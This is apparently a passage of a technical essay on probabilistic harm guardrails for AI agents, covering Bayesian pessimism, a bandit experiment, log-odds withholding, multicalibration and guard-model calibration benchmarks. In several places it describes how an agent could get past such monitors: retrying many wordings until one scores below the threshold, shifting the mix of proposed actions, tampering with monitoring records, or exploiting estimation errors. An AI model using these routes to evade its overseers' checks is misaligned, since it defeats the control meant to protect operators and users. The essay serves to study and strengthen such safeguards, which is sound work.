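*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* raises the estimate instead, by an amount that depends on the action. The guardrail considers many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that the action causes harm. Bayes' rule gives each theory's posterior probability from its prior probability and the data so far. The usual estimate of harm averages the theories' harm probabilities, weighted by their posteriors. The paper compares this to a vote by a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory, and the vote goes wrong when that member is in the minority. Using the theory that gives the highest probability of harm, among those that are still credible, protects against this.

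Suppose that an agent proposes a clean-up command, and three theories about it remain.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deletes only temporary files | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It also clears a shared cache | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| It also deletes old backups | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

The average estimate is the sum of the products, 0.0085, so a guardrail with t = 0.01 would allow the command. The paper gives two ways to choose a more cautious estimate.

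The estimate in Proposition 3.3 is the harm probability under the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Here that is the theory about backups, which gives 0.3. The proposition assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the list of theories is finite or countable, contains no two identical distributions, and includes the true theory with a prior above zero. Then, with probability 1, the estimate is at or above the true probability of harm from some observation onward.

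The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other. Write P for a theory's posterior and h for its harm probability. Then

P(true) × h(chosen) ≥ P(chosen) × h(chosen) ≥ P(true) × h(true).

The first step holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the second because the chosen theory has the largest product. Dividing by P(true) gives h(chosen) ≥ h(true). The proposition doesn't specify how many observations this takes.

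The true theory also has to be among those the guardrail considers. The paper gives the example of a fair coin and a guardrail that considers only two theories: that the coin is biased towards heads, or that it is equally biased towards tails. The guardrail never stops swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

Proposition 4.5 drops the assumptions that the observations are independent and the theories distinct, so it also covers an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns. It uses a plausibility parameter κ between 0 and 1. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest and keeps each one whose posterior is at least κ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest harm probability among those it keeps. If κ is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability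 at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action.

This works because the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior doesn't increase on average. By a standard inequality, the chance that the posterior ever drops below δ times the prior is then at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is also above κ, so the guardrail keeps the true theory.

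For the clean-up command, the guardrail keeps all three theories at κ = 0.01, and the estimate is 0.3. At κ = 0.05 it drops the theory about backups, and the estimate falls to 0.02. At κ = 0.1 it keeps only the first theory, and the estimate falls to 0.001, which is below the average of 0.0085. So a rule meant to be pessimistic can be less cautious than ordinary averaging when κ is too high.

The guarantee can require a very small κ. If the true theory is one of 1,024 equally likely ones and δ is 5%, κ has to be below about 0.00005. A theory detailed enough to predict what an agent's commands do to a company's systems would have a far smaller prior, so the guardrail would have to keep much less likely theories.

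If the estimate is never too low, though, it gives a stronger guarantee than calibration in one respect, because it bounds the probability of harm for each action separately, while calibration concerns averages over actions with the same score. An allowed action has a score below t, so its true probability of harm is also below t. This holds at any threshold, so there is no missed harm even when actions with the same score differ in risk.

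Pessimism also helps with questions that data can't settle. The paper considers two theories that differ only in whether they count harm that occurs or harm that the monitoring system records. While the monitoring works, both predict the same observations, so the data never favour either one. With a small enough κ, a guardrail keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. Checking calibration against recorded outcomes could not distinguish the theories before that attempt.

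### The exploding-bandit experiment

The researchers tested these ideas in a small bandit game in which the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. An agent chooses among ten arms for up to 25 steps. It knows which of ten features each arm has, but not which features bring a reward. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarding features it has, and random noise shifts each reward up or down. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical game.

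Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists corresponds to a theory, and the agent initially treats them as equally likely. It learns from each payment and favours arms that it expects to pay well. Before each step, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a cutoff. If no arms are left, the game ends.

The researchers ran 10,000 games at each of several cutoffs with four kinds of guardrail. The first used the average over theories, the second followed Proposition 3.3, and the third followed Proposition 4.5 with different values of κ. The fourth, a "cheating" guardrail included for comparison, had access to the hidden list and used the true probability.

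With κ close to 1, the guardrail following Proposition 4.5 rarely rejected an arm, and agents died often. Up to a point they also earned more, but at a cutoff of 0.1 early deaths began to reduce their total reward. With κ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so agents rarely died but earned little. Raising the cutoff didn't help much, because the estimates were usually well above the true probabilities. Intermediate values of κ gave results similar to simple averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail following Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious as the one with a low κ, although the game breaks that proposition's assumptions.

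A separate test, with no rejections or deaths, measured how often the estimate from Proposition 4.5 was above the true probability of harm. For larger values of κ, this happened much more often than the proposition guarantees, but mainly because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates at these values were usually too low. So even if a guardrail overestimates risk for most actions, its operator still has to check whether it does so for the dangerous ones.

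### A limit on each action does not limit the total

Even the cheating guardrail let agents die often at a cutoff of 0.1. Its probabilities were exactly right, so better calibration couldn't have helped. If each of 25 actions has a 0.1 chance of causing death, the chance of dying at some point is

1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

To keep the total chance of harm below 0.1 over 25 actions, the operator could lower the limit on each action to 0.1/25 = 0.004. This works even if the harms are not independent. For an agent that takes 100,000 actions, the same total would require a limit of one in a million per action. By the rule of three, checking that a group of actions is that safe takes about 3 million actions from the group with no harm.

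A running budget is more flexible. The guardrail adds up the scores of the actions it has allowed and blocks any action that would take the sum above 0.1. If each score is at least the action's true probability of harm at that moment, the expected number of harms is at most 0.1, and so is the chance of any harm. Like a forecast of total harm, the budget depends on the sizes of the scores, not just on whether they fall on the correct side of a threshold.

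When every harm adds the same loss, the total isn't a separate concern, because the threshold already implies that the operator should accept each small risk. Death is different because it ends the game. For harms like that, a threshold based on the loss from a single action doesn't account for how many more actions the agent will take.

### Withholding when the odds of harm rise

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues compares two predictions instead of looking at one. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm if the system releases an output, p₁, and the probability if it withholds it, p₀. It then compares their log-odds, where the log-odds of p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The rise is

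Δ = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)), or 0 if this is negative.

The system withholds the output if Δ is at least α, a limit that its designers choose, and instead returns a symbol meaning that it makes no prediction. With α = ln 2, about 0.69, it withholds any output that at least doubles the odds of harm.

The comparison avoids holding the system responsible for harm that would happen anyway. In LawZero's toxin example, releasing the answer leads to a 30% chance of harm. If the chance without an answer is 0.1%, releasing it multiplies the odds by about 430, and the system withholds the answer. If the user has a 25% chance of causing the harm without help, releasing the answer multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. With α = ln 2, the system would release it, even though doing so adds five percentage points to the chance of a deadly outcome.

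A doubling of the odds can therefore mean very different amounts of harm.

| Risk if withheld | Risk after the odds double | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.0098 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

In the cost model introduced at the start, withholding loses t + p₀ and releasing loses p₁, so withholding is right when p₁ − p₀ is at least t. With t = 0.01, the log-odds rule with α = ln 2 matches this criterion only when the risk without release, p₀, is about 1%. When p₀ is 0.0001, the rule withholds outputs that add a hundredth of the acceptable risk, t. When p₀ is 0.3, it may release outputs that add as much as sixteen times t. A relative rule makes more sense for catastrophes, where an increase from one in a billion to one in a million may matter a great deal but would fall below a fixed threshold of 0.01.

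But then the estimates need to be accurate relative to their own size. Suppose the true risks are 0.0001 without release and 0.0003 with it. The odds triple, so the system should withhold the output. If the guardrail overestimates the first risk by 0.0001 and gets the second right, the odds seem to rise by only half, and the system releases the output. An ECE of 0.001 would usually be considered excellent, but it allows errors ten times as large as the one that changed this decision.

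If both estimates are three times too high, the errors cancel, leaving the ratio between the estimates almost unchanged. But if both are too high by 0.001, they become 0.0011 and 0.0013, the odds seem to rise by about 18%, and the system again releases the output, so overestimating harm has made it less cautious. To err on the safe side here, a guardrail has to overestimate the risk of releasing without also overestimating the risk of withholding.

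Uncertainty about the background risk can have the same effect. Suppose that under a theory with a posterior of 99%, releasing an output raises the risk from 0.0001 to 0.001. Under the remaining theory, the risk is 0.3 whatever the system does. The average risk is about 0.0031 without release and 0.0040 with it, so the odds rise by only 29%, although under the more likely theory they rise tenfold. Taking the highest plausible estimate for each case separately would be worse, because both estimates would be 0.3 and would show no rise. A pessimistic guardrail of this kind would need to use the largest *rise* under any plausible theory.

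The design also replaces probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with a fixed minimum or maximum, because log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1. As a result, the rule can't detect changes in risk below the minimum. With a minimum of 0.001, an increase from 0.000001 to 0.0009 would count as no change, so the minimum has to be well below the risks that matter.

Bengio and colleagues count an underestimate of a small probability as a failure of epistemic caution if the predictor gives a probability below ρ/2 when the exact Bayesian posterior is above ρ, and likewise near 1. For ρ = 0.0001, a score below 0.00005 is a failure if the posterior is above 0.0001. They prove that the share of queries with such failures shrinks to zero as training continues, assuming that the predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in use. The proof doesn't show how much training a given ρ requires, and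 the few remaining failures could be on dangerous queries. The posterior can also be wrong if the data are insufficient.

The rule's limit applies to each release, so risk can accumulate here too. If the guardrail takes earlier releases into account, each one raises the baseline risk for the next. Ten releases that each nearly double the odds could take the risk from 0.0001 to about 9%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the rise in log-odds over the system's whole period of use. They stress that the rule for single releases doesn't ensure this, even with a perfect predictor, and suggest dividing the total among releases or keeping a running budget. If the rises add up, allowing the odds to double over 1,000 releases leaves an α of about 0.0007 for each. At a risk of 0.0001, the guardrail would have to detect a change in risk of less than one in ten million.

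### What pessimism costs

The four-level example shows how much pessimism an operator can tolerate. Suppose a guardrail ranks the levels correctly but multiplies every true rate by the same factor. With t = 0.01, the losses are as follows.

| Score as a multiple of the true rate | Levels blocked | Loss, in harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1/25 | none | 377 |
| 1/5 | D | 187 |
| 1 | B and D | 175 |
| 5 | B, C and D | 190 |
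| 10 | all | 1,000 |

Overestimating every risk fivefold raises the loss by only 15 harms compared with exact estimates. The loss is still lower than the original guardrail's 202, although that guardrail made smaller errors, in both directions. At a factor of ten, though, level A reaches the threshold, and the guardrail blocks 90,000 actions that it should allow, which makes the loss far higher than with no guardrail. Moderate pessimism adds little loss as long as it doesn't push the large group of routine actions over the threshold.

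Underestimates look less serious in this table only because the true rates are fixed and mostly low. Pessimistic estimates protect against true rates much higher than expected, and this protection matters more to an operator with little evidence about the most dangerous actions. An operator with enough outcomes to estimate the size of the overestimate can recover most of the lost usefulness by recalibrating the estimates or refitting the cutoff.

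Such outcomes are hard to get for actions that a pessimistic guardrail blocks. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists limiting overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit even a very large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. The paper's propositions don't limit overcaution, since an estimate of 1 for every action would satisfy them.

The paper suggests, as one remedy, having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to give the guardrail data on the outcomes of actions it would otherwise block. This could help with routine commands that people already know to be safe, but it would help less with actions that no mentor has tried or that a mentor would also consider too risky to demonstrate.

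Pessimism about theories also doesn't protect against errors in the calculation. The propositions use exact posteriors, but a practical guardrail would approximate them with a neural network. It would also have to search for the most worrying plausible theory for each action before the agent could act. If the search misses that theory, the estimate can be too low. The researchers leave open how to correct for these errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

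## Calibration across kinds of action, and the measured record of guard models

A calibrated guardrail can still allow very dangerous actions, because calibration only concerns the average over actions with the same score. Suppose that the threshold t is 0.01 and that a guardrail gives 1,000 clean-up commands a score of 0.005. Of these, 990 delete only temporary files and are harmless. The other 10 run in folders that also contain backups, and each has a 50% chance of destroying data that the company needs.

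The expected number of harms is 5, so the true rate is 0.005, the same as the score. The score is calibrated and the sign condition holds, so the guardrail allows all 1,000 commands. Blocking everything would be worse, with a loss equivalent to 10 harms. But blocking only the 10 backup commands would reduce the loss from 5 harms to 0.1.

### How much loss a shared score can cause

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure grouping loss at a given score as the variance of the true probabilities among cases with that score. For the clean-up commands, the variance is 0.01 × 0.5² − 0.005² = 0.002475.

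The variance doesn't determine the regret, because it doesn't show how many of the true probabilities are on the wrong side of the threshold. But it does limit it. If c(s) is below t, a harm counts as 1 and a block as t, then the regret per action from grouping is

at least: variance − c(s)(t − c(s)), or 0 if this is negative

at most: ½ × (√(variance + (t − c(s))²) − (t − c(s))).

The term subtracted in the lower bound is the largest variance possible without any regret. This variance occurs when every action has a harm probability of either 0 or t, so that allowing them all is still right. For the 1,000 clean-up commands, the bounds are 2.45 and 22.5 harms, and the actual regret is 4.9. The upper bound is of little use here, since it is more than four times the total harm these commands cause. The lower bound is more informative because an operator who knew only the variance could conclude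 from it that better information would prevent about half of the harm.

The researchers cannot observe the true probabilities, so they estimate the variance by dividing the cases that share a score into regions of similar inputs and comparing how often the outcome occurs in each. This estimate misses differences within a region, but including it helped them predict the improvement in decisions from further training in the hate speech experiments.

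### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each of many groups. Let c_g(s) be the fraction of actions in group g with score s that would cause harm. A guardrail is multicalibrated for a list of groups if c_g(s) = s for every group on the list and every score it gives in that group. The groups can overlap, so a command can be both a database command and one that runs at night. Rothblum and Yona trace the idea to a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and describe work that applies it to protected demographic groups.

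If the list includes backup commands, the guardrail in the example isn't multicalibrated, because their true rate is 0.5 and their score is 0.005. To be multicalibrated, it would have to score them 0.5 and the temporary-file commands 0. It would then block only the backup commands.

For a single known threshold, the weaker requirement that the sign condition hold within every group is enough to ensure that the guardrail makes no group worse off. Suppose that 3,000 actions have a score of 0.02. The finance team proposes 2,000 of them, with a true harm rate of 0.005, and the engineers propose the other 1,000, with a true harm rate of 0.05. The overall rate is 60/3,000 = 0.02, so the score is calibrated and blocking is right on average. But blocking the finance team's actions is as bad as 20 harms, at 0.01 each, and prevents only 10. If the finance team proposes no other actions, it would be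 better off without a guardrail. Rothblum and Yona identify this kind of harm to a subgroup as one that multicalibration prevents.

The condition also protects against changes in the mix of actions. If the groups don't overlap, the overall rate at a score is a weighted average of the groups' rates, so if every group's rate is below t, the overall rate is too, whatever the weights. Allowing actions at that score therefore remains correct even if an agent proposes far more actions from one group, as long as the actions within each group stay the same.

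Both benefits depend on choosing groups that separate dangerous actions from safe ones. If the only groups are departments, and each department proposes 99 temporary-file commands for every backup command, the score of 0.005 is calibrated in every department, but the guardrail still allows all the backup commands.

Each group also needs its own labelled sample, but checking a small group with a very high rate of harm takes only a few tests once someone has thought of the group. If an engineer tested ten backup commands in a simulation, the chance of seeing no harm would be less than 1 in 1,000.

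The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a form of multicalibration in which the language model itself defines the groups by labeling each example with yes-or-no attributes. A guardrail could use attributes such as whether a command is reversible or affects shared files. But if the model fails to detect the backups, its labels won't separate the dangerous commands either.

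Perez-Lebel and colleagues reuse the regions from their estimate to recalibrate the model. Their method replaces each score with the rate of the outcome among cases with the same score in the same region. With one region, this is ordinary recalibration by binning. Too many regions leave too few cases in each to estimate the rates. In the experiments, the method took less computing time than stacking or retraining the model's last layer, but it improved decisions less.

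### When the agent chooses what to propose

Suppose the agent starts proposing backup commands ten times as often, so there are 100 of them alongside the same 990 temporary-file commands. The true rate at a score of 0.005 becomes 50/1,090, or about 0.046. Neither the guardrail nor the risk of any command has changed, but the score is now too low by a factor of nine.

| Loss, in harms | 10 backup commands | 100 backup commands |
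|---|---|---|
| Allow every command with this score | 5 | 50 |
| Block every command with this score | 10 | 10.9 |
| Block only the backup commands | 0.1 | 1 |

A much smaller change would also have violated the sign condition, since the true rate is already above 0.01 with 21 backup commands. A calibration check on other traffic, such as commands written by people or by an earlier agent, therefore provides little assurance about an agent that proposes a different mix of commands.

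This can happen without the agent intending any harm. Its tasks may change, or training that rewards it for finishing tasks may favour whichever commands get through. Retrying has a similar effect. Suppose a dangerous command has many wordings, and the guardrail scores one in a hundred below the threshold. A wording chosen at random gets through 1% of the time, but an agent that tries 100 wordings, each scored independently, gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A test on random wordings would greatly understate the risk.

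The engineer can recalibrate the guardrail on the agent's own proposals. This would raise the score of the clean-up commands to 0.046, so the guardrail would block them all. The loss would fall from 50 harms to 10.9, although 990 of the 1,090 blocks would be needless. The engineer would also have to recalibrate again whenever the agent changed, including in response to the new scores.

Separating the commands is better, but it requires groups that distinguish them or a guardrail with more information. For example, the guardrail could list the contents of the folder before scoring the command. The loss would then be only 1 harm, and the agent couldn't hide the backups by rewording the command.

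### Early measurements of guard models

Most published measurements concern guard models, which are language models trained to classify users' prompts and other models' responses as safe or harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 public benchmarks. Six could classify both prompts and responses, and three could classify only responses. The researchers computed a model's scores by rescaling the probabilities it gave to its two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", so that they added up to 1.

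The table shows ECE for each task. The averages over models weight each model equally.

| ECE | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best model's average | 14.4% (WildGuard) | 11.4% (MD-Judge) |
| Worst model's average | 28.5% (Llama Guard) | 28.0% (HarmBench-Llama) |
| Average over models | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Average over models, adversarial set | 50.8% | 20.3% |

Two of the seven prompt benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, which distorts the comparison. A score of 0.3 is calibrated if 30% of the prompts that receive it are harmful, but in a test set of only harmful prompts, the rate is always 100%. Without those two benchmarks, WildGuard's average ECE is 18.1%, and a version of Aegis Guard has the lowest, at 15.5%. Llama Guard's falls to 19.7%, which is no longer the highest.

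The adversarial set contains prompts that disguise harmful requests, so its high ECE could partly reflect the same distortion. The undisguised harmful prompts from the same project, HarmBench, are a fairer comparison. The six models had an average ECE of 37.2% on those prompts and 50.8% on the adversarial set. This increase is still large, and it is much larger for the models that did best on the undisguised prompts. WildGuard's ECE rose from 6.3% to 34.9%, and Llama Guard 3's rose from 8.8% to 46.2%.

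Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%, far more than their accuracy justified. The Llama Guard models erred mostly by missing harmful content. On WildGuardMix, a mixed benchmark, the three versions of Llama Guard missed 35% to 61% of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged only 2% to 4% of safe ones.

Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. On adversarial requests, Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% for responses by Llama 2 to 49.4% for those by Solar, and WildGuard's from 9.2% to 37.3%. These subsets have only 33 to 69 responses each, and ECE tends to be too high in small samples, so some of the variation is noise. But the result suggests that an operator who replaces the agent should recheck the guardrail's calibration.

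Liu and colleagues also found systematic errors in the scores for one group of responses. They replaced responses with a blank, which is harmless whatever the user has asked. On average, the Llama Guard models gave the blank about a 63% probability of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16% to 29% after harmful ones. The models were partly judging the prompt instead of the response. A guardrail with the same weakness would tend to block harmless actions after a suspicious request.

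ECE is weak evidence of how these models would perform at a threshold of 0.01. The researchers used 15 equal bins for the confidence in the predicted label, so the top bin covers every score below about 0.067 and every score above 0.933. An action scored 0.0001 is in the same bin as one scored 0.06, although the guardrail should allow the first and block the second if the scores are right.

The error rates are more useful. On WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.4% of safe ones. If these rates held elsewhere, then with t = 0.01, blocking the prompts it flags would be worthwhile if more than about 0.07% of all prompts were harmful. Allowing the prompts it passes would be better than blocking them if fewer than about 2.7% of all prompts were harmful. Between these two rates, following the model's labels would be better than allowing or blocking everything.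 In the benchmark itself, 44% of all prompts are harmful, as are about 22% of those the model passes.

### What recalibration did to the guard models

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the scores without retraining the models. They fitted temperature scaling on one benchmark of 450 prompts and applied it to all the others. This reduced average ECE only from 21.1% to 20.5% for prompts and from 21.3% to 19.8% for responses. MD-Judge, the best calibrated model on responses, became less well calibrated.

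Fitting the temperature to data from the intended source worked better. With 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix, Llama Guard's ECE on that benchmark's prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, whereas a temperature fitted to the other benchmark lowered it only to 26.0%. This supports recalibrating a guardrail on the agent's own proposals, although a large error remained.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It divides the probability of each answer by the probability that the model gives that answer for a blank input, then rescales the results. This improved the calibration of five of the six models on prompts, but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it worsened the calibration of most models.

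WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 0.995/0.005 = 199. This raises a score of 0.005 to 0.5. The correction brought the ECE close to zero on the benchmarks with only harmful prompts, but on one where most prompts are safe, the ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. An operator who kept the same cutoff would unintentionally adopt a very pessimistic guardrail.

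### Newer measurements and the rate of harm

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The guard models' average ECE was 0.13 on benchmarks with no known overlap with their training data, versus 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The guard models also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

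Hu's results for the general-purpose models show that ECE reveals little about decisions. The table applies these models' error rates to 100,000 actions at t = 0.01, with either 1% or 0.1% of the actions being harmful.

| Model | ECE | False alarms | Misses | Loss in harms, 1% harmful | Loss in harms, 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 18.6% | 8.7% | 280 | 195 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 9.8% | 54.1% | 643 | 152 |
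| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 27.2% | 7.5% | 354 | 280 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 84.8% | 7.7% | 926 | 856 |
| Allow everything | | | | 1,000 | 100 |
| Block everything | | | | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have almost the same ECE, but when 1% of actions are harmful, OLMo's loss is more than twice as high. When 0.1% are harmful, every model in the table does worse than no guardrail because of so many false alarms. Losses from false alarms could be lower in real traffic, which may contain fewer borderline cases than these benchmarks. One of the benchmarks consists of safe and unsafe prompts in similar language.

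Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and benign items. OLMo's is 0.310 for harmful items and 0.063 for benign ones, which shows that it mostly errs by missing harm. But this isn't a test of multicalibration, because groups for multicalibration have to depend on what the guardrail can observe before the action happens, and it can't observe whether the action is harmful. Even a fully calibrated guardrail would usually seem miscalibrated on harmful items alone.

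Temperature scaling reduced the general-purpose models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision. The decisions stayed the same only because the cutoff was 0.5. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a number T. The log-odds of 0.5 are zero, so a score of 0.5 doesn't change and every other score stays on the same side of it. With T = 2.7, the lowest value in the study, a score of 0.001 becomes 0.07. A guardrail that applied a threshold of 0.01 to the new scores would block every action with an original score above about 0.000004.

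The new scores would be far too high for most guardrails, because they are calibrated for items of which half are harmful. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, describe a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, that makes it easier to correct for this. It estimates how likely the text would be if it were harmful and how likely if it were safe. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm = (likelihood if harmful / likelihood if safe) × (share harmful / share safe).

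The researchers assume equal shares of harmful and harmless actions, so the last factor is 1. If 1% of actions are harmful, the factor is 1/99, and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.01. With t = 0.01, the ordinary cutoff of 0.5 would be exactly right. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, the right cutoff on the original scores is about 0.91. Calibration on the benchmark at scores well above t can therefore matter a great deal, depending on how common harm is in use.

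This correction works for any score calibrated on a benchmark, but only if harmful actions in deployment resemble the benchmark's harmful items and safe actions resemble its safe ones. An agent that selects the actions most likely to pass the guardrail would break this assumption.

Lek and colleagues, who developed LLaDA-Guard, compared it with 12 other guard models, including newer ones such as Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. They also measured how often each model was wrong with a confidence above 90%. This measure is closer than ECE to what a guardrail operator needs, because it counts harmful texts that score below 0.1. But it combines them with confident false alarms, and its cutoff of 0.1 is ten times a blocking threshold of 0.01.

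Several models ranked texts well but made poor decisions at the cutoff of 0.5. On one benchmark of responses, the smallest ShieldGemma model scored 91 out of 100 for ranking, measured across all cutoffs, but its F1 at 0.5 was only 26. Refitting the cutoff would probably improve its decisions considerably.

The comparison also shows that some models overestimate harm on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. On these prompts, LLaDA-Guard gave the correct answer 88% of the time, WildGuard 77%, and the smaller of two Granite Guardian models only 28%. If such prompts were rare, an average over all prompts would hide much of this overcaution.

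### Agent guardrails that return only labels

Some guardrails for agents don't return probabilities. In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), language models check the actions of an agent that uses a desktop computer. Each model receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. It is also prompted to rate the risk as low, medium or high.

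Without probabilities, an engineer can't plot a calibration curve, add up the scores to forecast the remaining harm, or tell whether the guardrail blocks at 1% or at 30%. The operator can't set a lower threshold for a customer database than for a scratch file. The engineer could measure how often actions at each of the three risk levels cause harm. But if the low level contained both a command with a 0.01% risk and one with a 2% risk, no cutoff could separate them.

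Asking the model to state a number doesn't fully solve this. In Hu's study, the models' stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. But this scale has no value between roughly 90% and complete confidence, so it can't distinguish a harm probability of 0.1% from one of 5%.

In the OSGuard results, the best guardrail, which used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9% of 324 human-labelled actions correctly. Its precision and F1 for unsafe actions imply that it recognised about 69% of them. A guardrail using Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 48%, and DeAction, a guardrail from earlier research, recognised only 21% with the same model. Newer models may do better. About 40% of the test actions were unsafe, and researchers had a model write many of them for the test, so the results don't show how often allowed actions would cause harm in normal use.

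The guardrails did worst when the danger depended on the state of the computer. For example, saving a presentation under a given name is harmless unless a file with that name already exists, in which case it may destroy the old file. Tasks with such hidden constraints included 31 allowed, 6 unrelated and 21 unsafe actions. The four guardrails labelled between 43% and 57% of these correctly, while labelling every action "allowed" would have been right 53% of the time. A guardrail that doesn't account for the existing file treats a safe action and a dangerous one alike, as does one that doesn't account for the backups.

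Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also tested the best guardrail while an agent carried out 45 complete tasks of this kind. After a block, the guardrail explained its decision, and the agent could revise its proposal up to twice. If the agent kept proposing equally unsafe actions, and the guardrail had an independent 31% chance of missing each one, the chance that one got through would rise to 67% over three attempts. But the explanation may lead the agent to propose a safer action.

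Without the guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the guardrail stopped the other two. One of the stopped runs had been unsafe without the guardrail, and the other had been safe. The guardrail also turned one unsafe run into a safe one.
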